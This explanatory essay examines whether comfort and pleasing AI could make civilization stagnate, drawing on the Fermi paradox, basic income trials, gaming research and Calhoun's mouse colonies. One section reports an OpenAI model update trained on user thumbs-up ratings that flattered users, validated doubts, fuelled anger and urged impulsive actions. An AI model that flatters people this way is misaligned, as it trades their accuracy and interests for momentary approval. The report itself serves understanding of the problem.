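# Comfort, pleasing AI and the risk that civilization stagnates

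## The silent sky, pleasing AI and what stagnation means

Comfort-induced stagnation is a lasting halt in a civilization's development that occurs because its members are satisfied, not because anything prevents them from continuing. The idea comes up in two separate discussions. Some people have suggested that we see no alien civilizations because advanced societies lose interest in the universe. In discussions of artificial intelligence, some worry that machines that give people whatever they ask for could cause humanity to stagnate in the same way.

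### Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, most probably in the summer of 1950. During an unrelated conversation, he asked where everybody was, and the others laughed, understanding that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones collected the three companions' recollections in 1984 for *Where Is Everybody?*. Their wordings differed slightly, from Teller's "Where is everybody?" to York's "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" York also remembered Fermi going through a series of probabilities and concluding that aliens should have visited Earth many times. In York's account, Fermi then suggested that perhaps interstellar flight was impossible, civilizations did not last long enough, or they always judged the trip "not worth the effort". York warned that his memory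 of these last remarks was hazy and that Jones should probably discount them, so there is only weak evidence that the idea of aliens not bothering to visit is as old as Fermi's question.

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. Much of its force comes from timescales, which Bostrom (2008) works through in *Where Are They?*. The galaxy holds on the order of 100 billion stars and is about 100,000 light years across. Suppose one civilization builds a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that lands on a planet or asteroid, mines it for materials and launches copies of itself. Such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or might need twenty million at a hundredth. Intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, so even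 a head start on humanity that was small by comparison would have given a civilization time to fill the galaxy.

The usual tool for estimating how many civilizations there should be is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting in West Virginia:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

Here $N$ is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way whose signals humanity could detect now, and the seven factors are:

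- $R_*$, the number of suitable stars that form each year
- $f_p$, the fraction of those stars that have planets
- $n_e$, the number of planets per such system with an environment suitable for life
- $f_l$, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears
- $f_i$, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges
- $f_c$, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that develop technology detectable from afar
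- $L$, the average number of years for which such a civilization stays detectable

The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* compares this to estimating how many students attend a university by multiplying the number of freshmen who arrive each year by the number of years each student stays. The first six factors give the number of new transmitting societies each year, and $L$ is how long each one keeps transmitting. Drake suggested one new society a year and an average life of 10,000 years, which gives $N$ = 10,000.

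A loss of interest would mostly enter the equation through $L$, the factor that depends on how aliens behave. If the typical society stopped transmitting after 200 years, Drake's figure would fall from 10,000 to 200, whether those societies had destroyed themselves or just stopped caring. The equation also has no term for expansion, so it counts societies that transmit but leaves out the possibility that one of them settles a million other stars.

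Nobody knows the values of most of the factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found published estimates of $N$ ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million. They argue that carrying this uncertainty through the calculation gives a substantial chance that humanity is alone, in which case the silence needs no special explanation. Most writers on the inward turn (a surviving civilization's lasting loss of the wish to expand or explore) assume that the silence does need explaining.

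### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) frames the puzzle in a way that bears on humanity's future. It lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space: the right star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached, and an explosion of colonization. As far as anyone can see, nothing among the billion trillion stars in view has completed all nine, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever step or steps make the whole passage so unlikely.

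Humanity's prospects depend greatly on where the filter sits. Let $p$ be the chance that a given star produces a civilization at humanity's present level, and $q$ the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across space. With roughly $10^{22}$ stars in the observable universe, and ignoring light that has not yet had time to arrive, the expected number of visible civilizations is about $10^{22} \times p \times q$. The silence suggests that this number is not much above one, but it constrains only the product of $p$ and $q$. If $p$ is around $10^{-22}$, then $q$ can be close to one, which would put the filter behind humanity. If $p$ is as high as one in a million, about $10^{16}$ civilizations have reached humanity's present level, and $q$ can hardly be larger than $10^{-16}$.

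This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, the origin of life could not be the improbable step, and the filter would more likely lie ahead of us. Fossils of something like a vertebrate would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

A filter that lies ahead has to keep almost every civilization from becoming visible. Extinction through war would do that, but so would an inward turn, which need not kill anyone. Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, for example, blames the appeal of simulated rewards.

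### Three things called stagnation

Writers who warn of stagnation may mean that technology stops advancing, that a civilization stops expanding, or that people stop putting sustained effort into difficult goals. In stories about decadence, all three tend to happen at once, but in principle any of them can happen alone.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. People living under such a regime might be as ambitious as anyone alive today. They could compete for office, write symphonies and, if they used approved ship designs, settle the outer planets.

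A government can also end expansion by decree. Hanson gives the example of imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time. Such a policy still lets scholars study and craftsmen improve their methods.

AI makes it easier to picture the case in which only striving stops, because people would no longer have to do the work. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that many copies of Claude working autonomously might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. If AI took over still more of the work, people could give up research entirely while technology kept improving. Expansion might continue as well. Hanson expects that even "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts" would want more and more matter and energy to run better computers, and self-replicating probes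 could collect it for them.

The difference is easy to miss when the silent sky and pleasing AI are discussed together. Telescopes could at most show that civilizations do not expand or send signals, while the worry about AI starts with people who no longer try.

### What AI can be aligned with

Aligned AI does what the people it serves want, but people have long disagreed about which wants should count. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six candidates: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and values, meaning what an individual or a society believes the AI morally ought to do. For the question of stagnation, it is enough to distinguish momentary wishes, considered aims and idealized values.

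Suppose a student on a programming course has an exercise due tomorrow and asks an AI for the answer. If the AI follows her momentary wish, it gives her working code. If it follows her considered aims, it offers a hint, because she enrolled to learn. If it follows her idealized values, it does what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had reasoned well about them. It might still offer a hint, or it might advise her to drop the course, because machines now program better than she ever will and she would rather spend the year on something else.

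Momentary wishes are the easiest to observe, but the case against relying on them is well developed. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them through ignorance, addiction or giving too little weight to the future. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so somebody who has had few opportunities may come to want very little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking on a link, which may neither benefit a person nor reflect what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats all preferences as proxies for a person's values, useful as evidence but the wrong thing to aim at.

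Idealized values have the opposite problem, since nobody can observe them. Someone has to correct people's actual preferences, and Gabriel notes that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing almost any goal, including a self-destructive one.

Anthropic's document, by Askell and Carlsmith, comes closest to the middle course. It separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and accepts only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who needs a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case providing it is fine. It may not be if they have said they want to get better at programming. The document also states that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user".

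"Pleasing" is the right word for AI that serves momentary wishes, because people's immediate approval or enjoyment shapes its behaviour, whether or not the result serves their longer-term aims. This can happen without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model writes responses, a set of signals scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If one signal is whether users liked the answer, training shifts the model towards answers that users like at the moment of reading.

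Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT‑4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together with other changes this weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A few expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An AI that told the truth and supplied endless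 entertainment, without flattering anyone, could also count as pleasing AI.

### The argument in full

Whether a comfortable halt would be a catastrophe depends partly on the definition of catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. One of his four classes of existential risk is permanent stagnation short of technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities close to the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature.

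Bostrom estimates that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be at least $10^{16}$ lives, or about $10^{18}$ years of human life. If their descendants settle the accessible universe, his lower bound is $10^{34}$ years. A contented civilization that stayed on Earth could still have the $10^{18}$ years, but it would forgo the rest. That loss is enormous if the value of good lives adds up, as Bostrom assumes for the purpose of the estimate.

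In these terms, the worry about comfort and AI comes to six premises:

1. Advanced societies can satisfy people's desires cheaply.
2. Satisfied people strive less.
3. Pleasing AI speeds this up, because it makes satisfaction cheaper still and effort less necessary.
4. The effect reaches everyone.
5. The effect lasts.
6. The result is a great loss, because civilization settles far below what it could have become.

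Anyone who accepts all six premises should regard pleasing AI as a source of existential risk. The argument depends on the later premises as much as the earlier ones. If some groups resist pleasing AI, they can go on developing civilization while everyone else relaxes. If the effect wears off after a few generations, civilization only pauses. And if contentment is worth as much as whatever it displaced, stagnation isn't a loss.

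People who explain the silent sky by an inward turn reason backwards from the silence to support premises 1, 2, 4 and 5. If many civilizations have reached humanity's stage and none has become visible, easy satisfaction (premise 1) that saps effort (premise 2) might have stopped them, since any technological species could stumble on it. But to explain the silence, it would have to stop virtually all of them, as Bostrom requires of any candidate for a future filter. Premise 4 therefore needs a wider scope than it does in the worry about humanity, because the effect has to reach every civilization as well as everyone within each. The effect would also have to be permanent (premise 5), because a civilization that changed its mind after fifty thousand years would still have had ample time to fill the galaxy. The silence doesn't support premise 3, which needs evidence about what AI does to people,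 or premise 6, which needs an ethical argument.

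## Comfort and simulated rewards as the reason for the silence

Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote his 2006 essay in reply to the website Edge's question "What is your dangerous idea?" He answered that the aliens "just get addicted to computer games" and forget to send radio signals or colonize space. In a couple of pages, he proposes a specific mechanism, and evidence about humans is relevant to most of its steps.

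### Fake fitness

Biological fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in leaving descendants. No animal can perceive it directly, because most of the result arrives after the animal has acted and often after it has died. Evolved minds respond instead to cues that used to accompany fitness. People want tasty food and attractive mates because tasty food tended to keep our ancestors alive and attractive mates tended to produce healthy children. Miller thinks any evolved mind must work this way, so he expects aliens to share the weakness.

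Technology can supply a cue without the thing it signals, usually for less money or effort. Soda is cheaper than fresh fruit juice. Watching *Friends* takes less effort than maintaining real friendships, and filming *Star Wars* is far easier than colonizing a galaxy. Miller calls this "fake fitness". He says the technology improves much faster than people's psychological resistance to it, so each generation faces temptations that its ancestors never faced.

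The decline that follows is slow. Young people neglect sport, homework and dating, and the talented ones go to work for the entertainment industry. Society spends more on its pleasures and less on its children, until the species dies out without war or plague. Miller's aliens would therefore fall silent when they turn inward, before they become extinct. He allows that some lineages might resist the temptation and outlast the rest.

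The first half of this is hard to dispute, since people do buy soda and pornography. It is less clear that a substitute for one reward will replace everything else a person wanted. Entertainment can also make people want the real thing more. In the comments under Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2007), an early blog post about the essay, one reader objected that science fiction expresses a longing for other worlds and doesn't substitute for them. Another, who had written a book on the biology of *Star Trek*, credited *20,000 Leagues under the Sea* with helping to inspire a career in science. Two comments don't settle the question, but Miller's argument depends on simulated exploration reducing the demand for real exploration, and he doesn't show that it does.

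### Patents, careers and games

Miller argues that humanity is already on this path, starting with patents. He writes that most inventions around 1900 concerned physical reality, such as cars, aeroplanes and vacuum cleaners, but that by 2005 most concerned virtual entertainment. His evidence is that the companies with the most patents were usually IBM, Matsushita, Canon, Hewlett-Packard, Micron, Samsung, Intel, Hitachi, Toshiba and Sony, rather than Boeing or Toyota.

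The list shows that electronics companies patent a great deal, but not what their inventions are for. Intel's processors run medical scanners and simulations of aircraft wings as well as games, and Hitachi builds trains. Industries also differ in how readily they patent, so a ranking of companies by patents is a poor guide to where a society puts its effort.

Miller writes that MIT graduates apply to design games for Electronic Arts rather than rockets for NASA, but he gives no figures. A fair test would need application figures for several decades, along with the number of jobs NASA offered in each decade.

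His remarks on games and novels are even looser. He says that people would rather play a virtual ape on the Xbox 360 than be a real human, and that people read more novels and had fewer children after the invention of the printing press. But printing spread through Europe in the fifteenth century, and birth rates there didn't begin their lasting fall until around 1800 at the earliest. These examples illustrate the mechanism, but judging its strength requires studies that measured what people did.

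### Money without work

Cash payments test the broader claim that people strive less when their wants are easier to satisfy, though they don't simulate anything. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report on one of the most generous American trials, the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month, with no conditions, to 1,000 people chosen at random from 3,000 participants. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, with an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by around 40%.

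In the paper's September 2025 revision, recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in work than the control group. They worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800, or roughly 5%, less a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar the programme paid out, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. The employment figure depends a good deal on the data source. The fall is 2.2 points using surveys alone, 6.6 using state employment records alone, and 3.9 using both.

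How people used the time matters more for Miller's argument. Participants filled in time diaries on a phone app, and leisure increased the most. The researchers could rule out even small changes in the time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for a job or self-improvement. Recipients took more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to have started one. They also earned no more degrees, although the younger ones may have studied a little more. These results give little support to the hope that a secure income would release a great deal of hidden ambition.

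Recipients also did not withdraw from work in large numbers. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, 58% of them had jobs at the start, during the pandemic, and 72% had jobs at the end, compared with 59% and 74% of the control group. The difference in work between the groups grew during the programme, then shrank after the payments stopped and was no longer statistically significant. Recipients reported greater well-being only in the first year. If people get used to extra comfort that quickly, it may not satisfy them for long enough to stop them wanting things.

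Other trials have mostly found smaller effects. Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with those of several American trials, including Chelsea Eats in Massachusetts, Baby's First Years, which pays low-income mothers, and one in Compton, California. The blogger himaginary (2024), in *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, reproduces the Compton researchers' abstract, which breaks the result down by type of worker. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* reports a three-year trial in Germany among people who, according to the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, already had jobs and took home €1,100 to €2,600 a month. DW reported that more than two million people applied to take part.

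| Trial | Payment | Sample | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | about $500 a month for two years | 695 households paid, 1,402 controls | none for full-time workers; participation 13 points lower among those who had worked part-time |
| Chelsea Eats | $400 a month for nine months | 1,067 people paid, 730 controls | no significant effect on employment or hours |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month for 72 months | 400 mothers paid, 600 others given $20 a month | none on mothers' employment |
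| Germany | €1,200 a month for three years | 122 people paid, 1,580 controls | none on employment; a small, statistically insignificant shift to part-time work |

The German result is encouraging for supporters of basic income, and WU Vienna's *Long-term study finds stable labor supply and lasting gains in well-being* (2026) presents it that way. But among only 122 recipients, a fall in employment as large as the American one would be about five people, which the trial could easily miss. The German recipients did enrol in slightly more training or education. Their gain in well-being lasted, unlike the Americans', so satisfaction may not always fade.

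Reviews that average across guaranteed income pilots tend to find no harm to employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that were randomized trials with published employment results, the money raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, likewise finds no appreciable disincentive to work. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) argues that cash strengthens employment, citing among other evidence a substantial increase in full-time work in nearly 60% of programmes.

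That last argument needs care, because the synthesis includes programmes without a randomized control group. Employment among OpenResearch's recipients rose by 14 points, which would look like a success if it hadn't also risen by 15 points among the people who got $50. The synthesis's averages also include many payments too small or brief to make anybody comfortable. A large payment over three years is better evidence of what comfort does, and it points to a small fall in work.

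Larger falls in work are possible. Vivalt and colleagues cite a study of three-generation households in South Africa, in which working-age adults worked much less once someone in the household began receiving a pension. They also cite a review of seven government cash programmes in developing countries that found no systematic effect on work.

Lottery winnings offer a different test because the money isn't withdrawn after three years. Since luck decides who wins, economists can compare people who won large sums with similar players who won little or nothing. Vivalt and colleagues say the fall in work in their own trial was arguably larger than Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote found among American winners in 2001, or than Cesarini and colleagues found in Sweden in 2017. It was smaller than Golosov and colleagues found in the United States in 2023. They warn that the payments and samples differ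 too much for a direct comparison, and that lottery players may be richer and more willing to take risks than the people a guaranteed income would serve.

Many lottery winners who cut back on work still keep their jobs. In the Swedish study, people who stopped working accounted for about 40% of the response over five years, and people who worked less accounted for the rest. In the study by Golosov and colleagues, the split was roughly even, and low-income winners were more likely to stop working entirely.

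### Video games and young men's hours

Miller blames better entertainment, not higher income, so the research closest to his claim is *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020). American men aged 21 to 30 have worked noticeably less since the early 2000s and have spent much more time on video games and other recreational computing. Either change could have caused the other, since men who lose their jobs have more time to play, and men with better games may be less keen to work.

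Aguiar and colleagues separate the two with time diaries from the American Time Use Survey. They first estimate how each activity responds when people have more free time for reasons unrelated to the activity itself. For this they use differences between states and industries, some of which the Great Recession hit much harder than others. If $h_i$ is the time a person spends on activity $i$ and $H$ is total leisure, the quantity they want is

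$$\beta_i = \frac{\partial \ln h_i}{\partial \ln H}$$

or the percentage by which time on the activity grows when total leisure grows by 1%. For young men and recreational computing, $\beta_i$ is about 2.5. The researchers call such an activity a leisure luxury, because it takes up a disproportionate share of any extra free time.

Between 2004–2007 and 2014–2017, young men's recreational computing rose by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week. The increase in their total leisure predicts a rise of only 22%. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the other 38 points to better technology, and they convert the excess into a change in quality, $\theta_i$, with the formula

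$$\Delta \ln \theta_i = \frac{1}{\beta_i \bar{\eta} - 1}\left(\Delta \ln h_i - \frac{\beta_i}{\beta_j}\,\Delta \ln h_j\right)$$

The term in brackets is the growth in computing time beyond what the growth in a reference activity $j$ would predict. The reference activity is sleep and personal care, chosen on the assumption that the technology of sleeping has hardly changed. The fraction in front converts the extra time into extra quality, using $\bar{\eta}$, the average responsiveness of leisure activities to the value of a person's time.

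On this calculation, better games and computers raised the value of young men's free time by 2.5%. With standard assumptions about how people trade work against leisure, that lowers their working hours by 2.2%, nearly half of the fall the survey recorded. This reduction also explains almost three-quarters of the growth in the gap between younger and older men's hours. There was no such effect for older men and a much smaller one for women.

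This supports Miller, because better simulated rewards seem to have drawn people away from work. The effect is about fifty minutes a week, and that estimate depends on the model, particularly on the last step from the value of time to hours worked. The researchers don't claim that games explain the collapse in young men's work during the Great Recession, which they attribute almost entirely to other causes, such as a shortage of jobs. They add that young men increasingly live with older relatives, so somebody else may be paying for their free time.

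The paper doesn't test whether people become "addicted", which is Miller's strongest word. Its model assumes that how much people enjoy leisure in one period doesn't depend on the period before, and Aguiar and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether some activities are habit-forming. If gaming is, its long-run effect could be larger than 2.2%.

### Falling birth rates

Falling birth rates are the part of Miller's story that most looks like it has come true. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams post made this point in 2007, and rates have fallen further since. The United Nations estimates that women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. More than half of all countries are below 2.1 children per woman, roughly the rate at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023.

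Demographers have several explanations, most of them compatible. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family they want, and contraception lets them stop there. Women with more education and paid work give up more by having a child. Housing and schooling have become expensive in many cities, and people form couples later or not at all. Some researchers put more weight on changing priorities, because adults now want to do more things that compete with parenthood. Miller's explanation is a version of this one, in which entertainment competes with parenthood.

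The timing of falling birth rates doesn't fit entertainment as the main cause. France's birth rate was falling well before radio existed. Most American homes got television in the 1950s, when American women were having more children than they had for decades. In Bangladesh, fertility fell from nearly seven children per woman around 1970 to about two, mostly while the country was very poor. Phones and games could still have contributed to more recent declines in rich countries, though much else changed there too.

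Having fewer children doesn't mean people are making less effort, either. Miller expects work and child-rearing to decline together as people turn to pleasure. But in most rich countries, women's paid employment rose in the same decades that births fell. South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, along with long working hours and fierce competition over schooling, and that competition is one proposed cause of the low birth rate.

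Low birth rates could in principle end a species gradually, as Miller supposes, but they would have to stay low for a very long time. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would take around forty generations, or some 1,200 years, to fall to a thousand. Any group that kept having larger families would make up most of the population long before then.

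### Calhoun's mice

People who think abundance ruins societies often cite Universe 25, a mouse colony that the ecologist John B. Calhoun set up in 1968 at the US National Institute of Mental Health. His 1973 account, *Death Squared*, describes a square metal pen 2.57 metres wide, with walls the mice couldn't climb. The pen had 256 nest boxes, no predators, and always enough food, water and nesting material. Calhoun put in four pairs of mice.

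After the first litters, the mouse population doubled about every 55 days and reached 620 on day 315. Growth then slowed to a doubling every 145 days, in what Calhoun called the stagnation phase, and stopped on day 560 with about 2,200 mice. No mouse born after day 600 survived past weaning. By June 1972 there were 122 left, and Calhoun expected the last male to die the following May.

The behaviour of the mice made the colony famous. Males who failed to win a territory gathered in the middle of the floor and attacked one another. Mothers abandoned or wounded their young. Many of the males born later neither fought nor courted females. They ate, drank, slept and groomed themselves, and Calhoun called them the "beautiful ones" because they had no scars. They can easily seem like Miller's gamers.

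Calhoun himself explained it differently. In the wild, young animals that can't find a place in the group leave. In the pen they had to stay, so adults soon far outnumbered the available social roles, and fighting over those roles destroyed the normal behaviour of both winners and losers. Pups whose mothers rejected them early never learned to court or to raise young. At the peak, each mouse had about thirty square centimetres of floor, less than the area of a credit card, although the walls and nest boxes gave them more room. A fifth of the nest boxes were empty, so the problem was too much contact with no way to leave, rather than a shortage of nesting space.

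The experiment provided plentiful food but didn't isolate its effect, which would have required a second colony with the same food and somewhere to go. An earlier project of Calhoun's comes closer to that comparison. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2008) describes a quarter-acre outdoor pen in which he expected as many as 5,000 rats. The population levelled off at about 150 and never exceeded 200 in the two years he watched it. Those rats had far more space each, and the colony didn't collapse.

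Calhoun did encourage the gloomier reading. He called his pens utopias, gave the animals names that suggested human types, and told an interviewer, "If we try to make everyone totally happy, we'll destroy mankind." But Ramsden and Adams show that he thought people could adapt to density, and that he spent much of his later career designing enclosures in which rodents could cooperate at close quarters. Other researchers looked for similar effects of crowding in humans. Some found them, some found none, and some found that denser places did better.

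Calhoun's mouse experiment is itself in doubt. In *Mouse Utopia*, the writer Gwern found only two partial replications by other researchers. In 1966 Kessler mixed four strains of mice and reached very high densities, but the populations stayed stable and the mice bred normally again when he moved them somewhere less crowded. In 1971 Hammock's main colony settled at a low density. Calhoun started with eight mice of a single inbred strain, so Gwern suggests that harmful mutations or disease could have caused the sterility. Calhoun tested for bacteria at the population's peak and found nothing that would explain it, but this did not rule out other infections or genetics. When a colleague of his moved mice from the crowded pens into empty ones, they failed to recover, unlike Kessler's. Either damage in early life or a genetic fault would explain that.

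Universe 25 was also a single run. According to The Scientist, it was the first of Calhoun's crowding experiments he was able to complete. Gwizdałła and Duś (2026), in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, tried to reproduce it on a computer and had to guess many of the numbers because Calhoun hadn't reported them. Only a few dozen of their thousands of runs came close to his population figures at the end of the rapid growth, and in some runs the colony died out early. They concluded that his result may be one of many possible outcomes.

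### From fewer hours to lost ambition

The human studies support a modest version of the claim that satisfied people strive less. An unconditional income that raised household income by 40% reduced work by around 5%, and better games may have reduced young men's hours by 2%. A 5% drop in work across a whole economy would be significant. But paid work is a rough measure of striving, because employment figures don't distinguish a man who gives up a warehouse shift to play games from one who gives it up to write a novel. The OpenResearch diaries suggest that recipients more often chose leisure, though they still worked the great majority of their previous hours.

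Extending these results to a civilization that can satisfy almost any desire is guesswork. OpenResearch's recipients still had to earn most of their living and knew when the money would stop. The response might be far larger if nobody needed a job, but no trial has tested that. It might also level off, because people who no longer work for money can still want status or the answer to a question.

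These studies report averages, but research and exploration have always depended on a small minority that none of them examined. A 5% fall in the working hours of low-income Americans could leave observatories and rocket factories as busy as before. If simulated rewards appealed most to people who would otherwise have become engineers, as Miller fears, the damage could be serious even though the national figures would barely change. His explanation of the silence requires the loss to reach nearly all of that minority, and only the remark about MIT graduates suggests that this is happening.

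## Other reasons a civilization might stop expanding

Astronomers had discussed the possibility of civilizations that survive for a time without spreading since the early 1960s, before Miller wrote about it. Most of their explanations involve crises, physical limits or caution rather than pleasure, though one of the oldest mentions comfort.

### Four ways for a civilization to end

In 1961, forty-five years before Miller's essay, the German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published *The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations* in *Science*. He wanted to estimate the distance to the nearest society that humanity could talk to, which depends on how long such societies last. In a passage quoted in Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII*, he attributed the rise of science and technology largely to "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life". He warned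 that unless a society controls these drives in time, the first leads to total destruction and the second to "biological or mental degeneration".

Von Hoerner listed four endings for a technical civilization and gave each a probability and an average time until it happens:

| Ending | Probability | Average lifetime | Years added to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 5% | 100 years | 5 |
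| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 years | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 15% | 30,000 years | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 years | 2,000 |

Weighting each lifetime by its probability gives an average of about 6,500 years. Violence ends almost two-thirds of these civilizations but adds only 23 years to the average because it ends them so quickly. At any given moment, therefore, nearly all existing civilizations would be ones that eventually degenerate (69%) or lose interest (31%).

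Von Hoerner's numbers were guesses, and in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem called the probabilities arbitrary. He also objected to projecting the Cold War onto other planets, because he thought that on many worlds one power might unite everyone before two rivals could destroy each other. He expected von Hoerner's defenders to blame decline on hedonism and consumerism instead. But he thought a few civilizations should last a million years whatever the average lifespan was, and should have spread among the stars long ago.

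### Too stable to explore

Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, returned to the subject and said much less about easy living. He expected every technical civilization to undergo a change of interest, after which "technology is just used to keep things going" and people put their main effort into something else. As a free guess, he gave the technical phase 100,000 years. If the galaxy has two billion habitable planets and intelligence began appearing five billion years ago, the number of technical civilizations now is

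$$2 \times 10^9 \times \frac{10^5}{5 \times 10^9} = 40{,}000$$

with neighbours about 500 light-years apart. If the change came before a society could do anything on an interstellar scale, astronomers would see nothing of it.

He called the new interests unpredictable. A society might go silent but keep striving, because it had taken up an art or a form of contemplation that humans have never thought of and was pursuing it as hard as it once pursued physics.

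His other explanation was that technology produces crises, and only heavily controlled societies survive them. The steps are roughly these:

1. Technology makes a society dangerous to itself, through overpopulation, weapons and, later, genetic decline.
2. The survivors are societies that have developed strong safeguards against every possible crisis.
3. These societies come to value reason over emotion, but most motives for going into space are emotional, such as being first or doing something difficult.
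4. Eventually they no longer want any great enterprise, or no longer allow one.

He thought that making survival an absolute priority could lead to absolute stagnation, because every kind of progress involves some danger over a long enough period. He added that selective breeding could make this "irreversible stagnation", presumably meaning that a society could breed out the people who would have wanted to end it. By then he thought that medicine caused biological degeneration by keeping people with hereditary diseases alive to have children. He expected this to become serious in about a thousand years and thought societies would respond with artificial or guided breeding.

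Von Hoerner favored a combination of stabilization and a change of interest, set off by a series of crises. The people in this scenario may not be comfortable. They live under regimentation because their ancestors nearly destroyed themselves.

Some of his reasoning about crises can now be checked. He found that the growth rate of the human population had risen in proportion to the population itself, which gives the curve

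$$N(t) = \frac{C}{t_\infty - t}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $t_\infty$ is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. The best fit to the previous 2,000 years put that date at about 2026. He didn't expect an infinite population, but he did argue that avoiding disaster would require government regimentation, because voluntary limits would fail. In 2026 there are about 8.3 billion people, and the annual growth rate has fallen from around 2% in the late 1960s to below 1%. China used coercion on a huge scale, but birth rates fell in most other countries without it. At least one of his crises eased without a general need for the controls that were supposed to end ambition.

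His example about war is harder to judge. He supposed that weapons systems become obsolete every seven years and that each replacement carries a 10% chance of war, so that after 46 years a war is more likely than not to have happened. On the same assumption, the chance of no war between 1973 and 2026 is 45%, so the absence of a nuclear war so far is little evidence of whether he was right.

Six years later, Mirjana Gearhart of the magazine *Cosmic Search* asked von Hoerner what would happen if humanity lost its instinct to explore and became complacent. In the interview, published in 1979 as *von Hoerner on SETI*, he first described the opposite possibility, in which people might settle the Moon and Mars, then send out "mobile homes" on voyages lasting many generations, and colonize the galaxy much as the Polynesians colonized the Pacific. He then suggested that societies might either blow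 themselves up or stagnate, with little in between, because rules strict enough to remove every danger would also remove curiosity.

He was not convinced that this could explain the silence. He estimated that the galaxy had a billion habitable planets, and he couldn't believe that survival would require stagnation on all of them "without an exception or two". Every explanation in this section also has to apply without exception.

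Von Hoerner thought contact with other civilizations might cure stagnation by providing competition at distances that make war impossible. The difficulty is that a society has to be stable enough to run a project for thousands of years while it still has the enthusiasm to start one.

### Growth that cannot last

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) questions the assumption that civilizations keep growing exponentially, which underlies the usual case for rapid colonization of the galaxy. It argues that human groups that grow exponentially often, and perhaps always, exhaust their resources, and that a civilization on that path must slow down or collapse. Slow-growing civilizations may exist without having reached Earth, and fast-growing ones may have spread widely and then collapsed. On this view, the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial civilizations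 rules out only those that grew exponentially across the galaxy and lasted.

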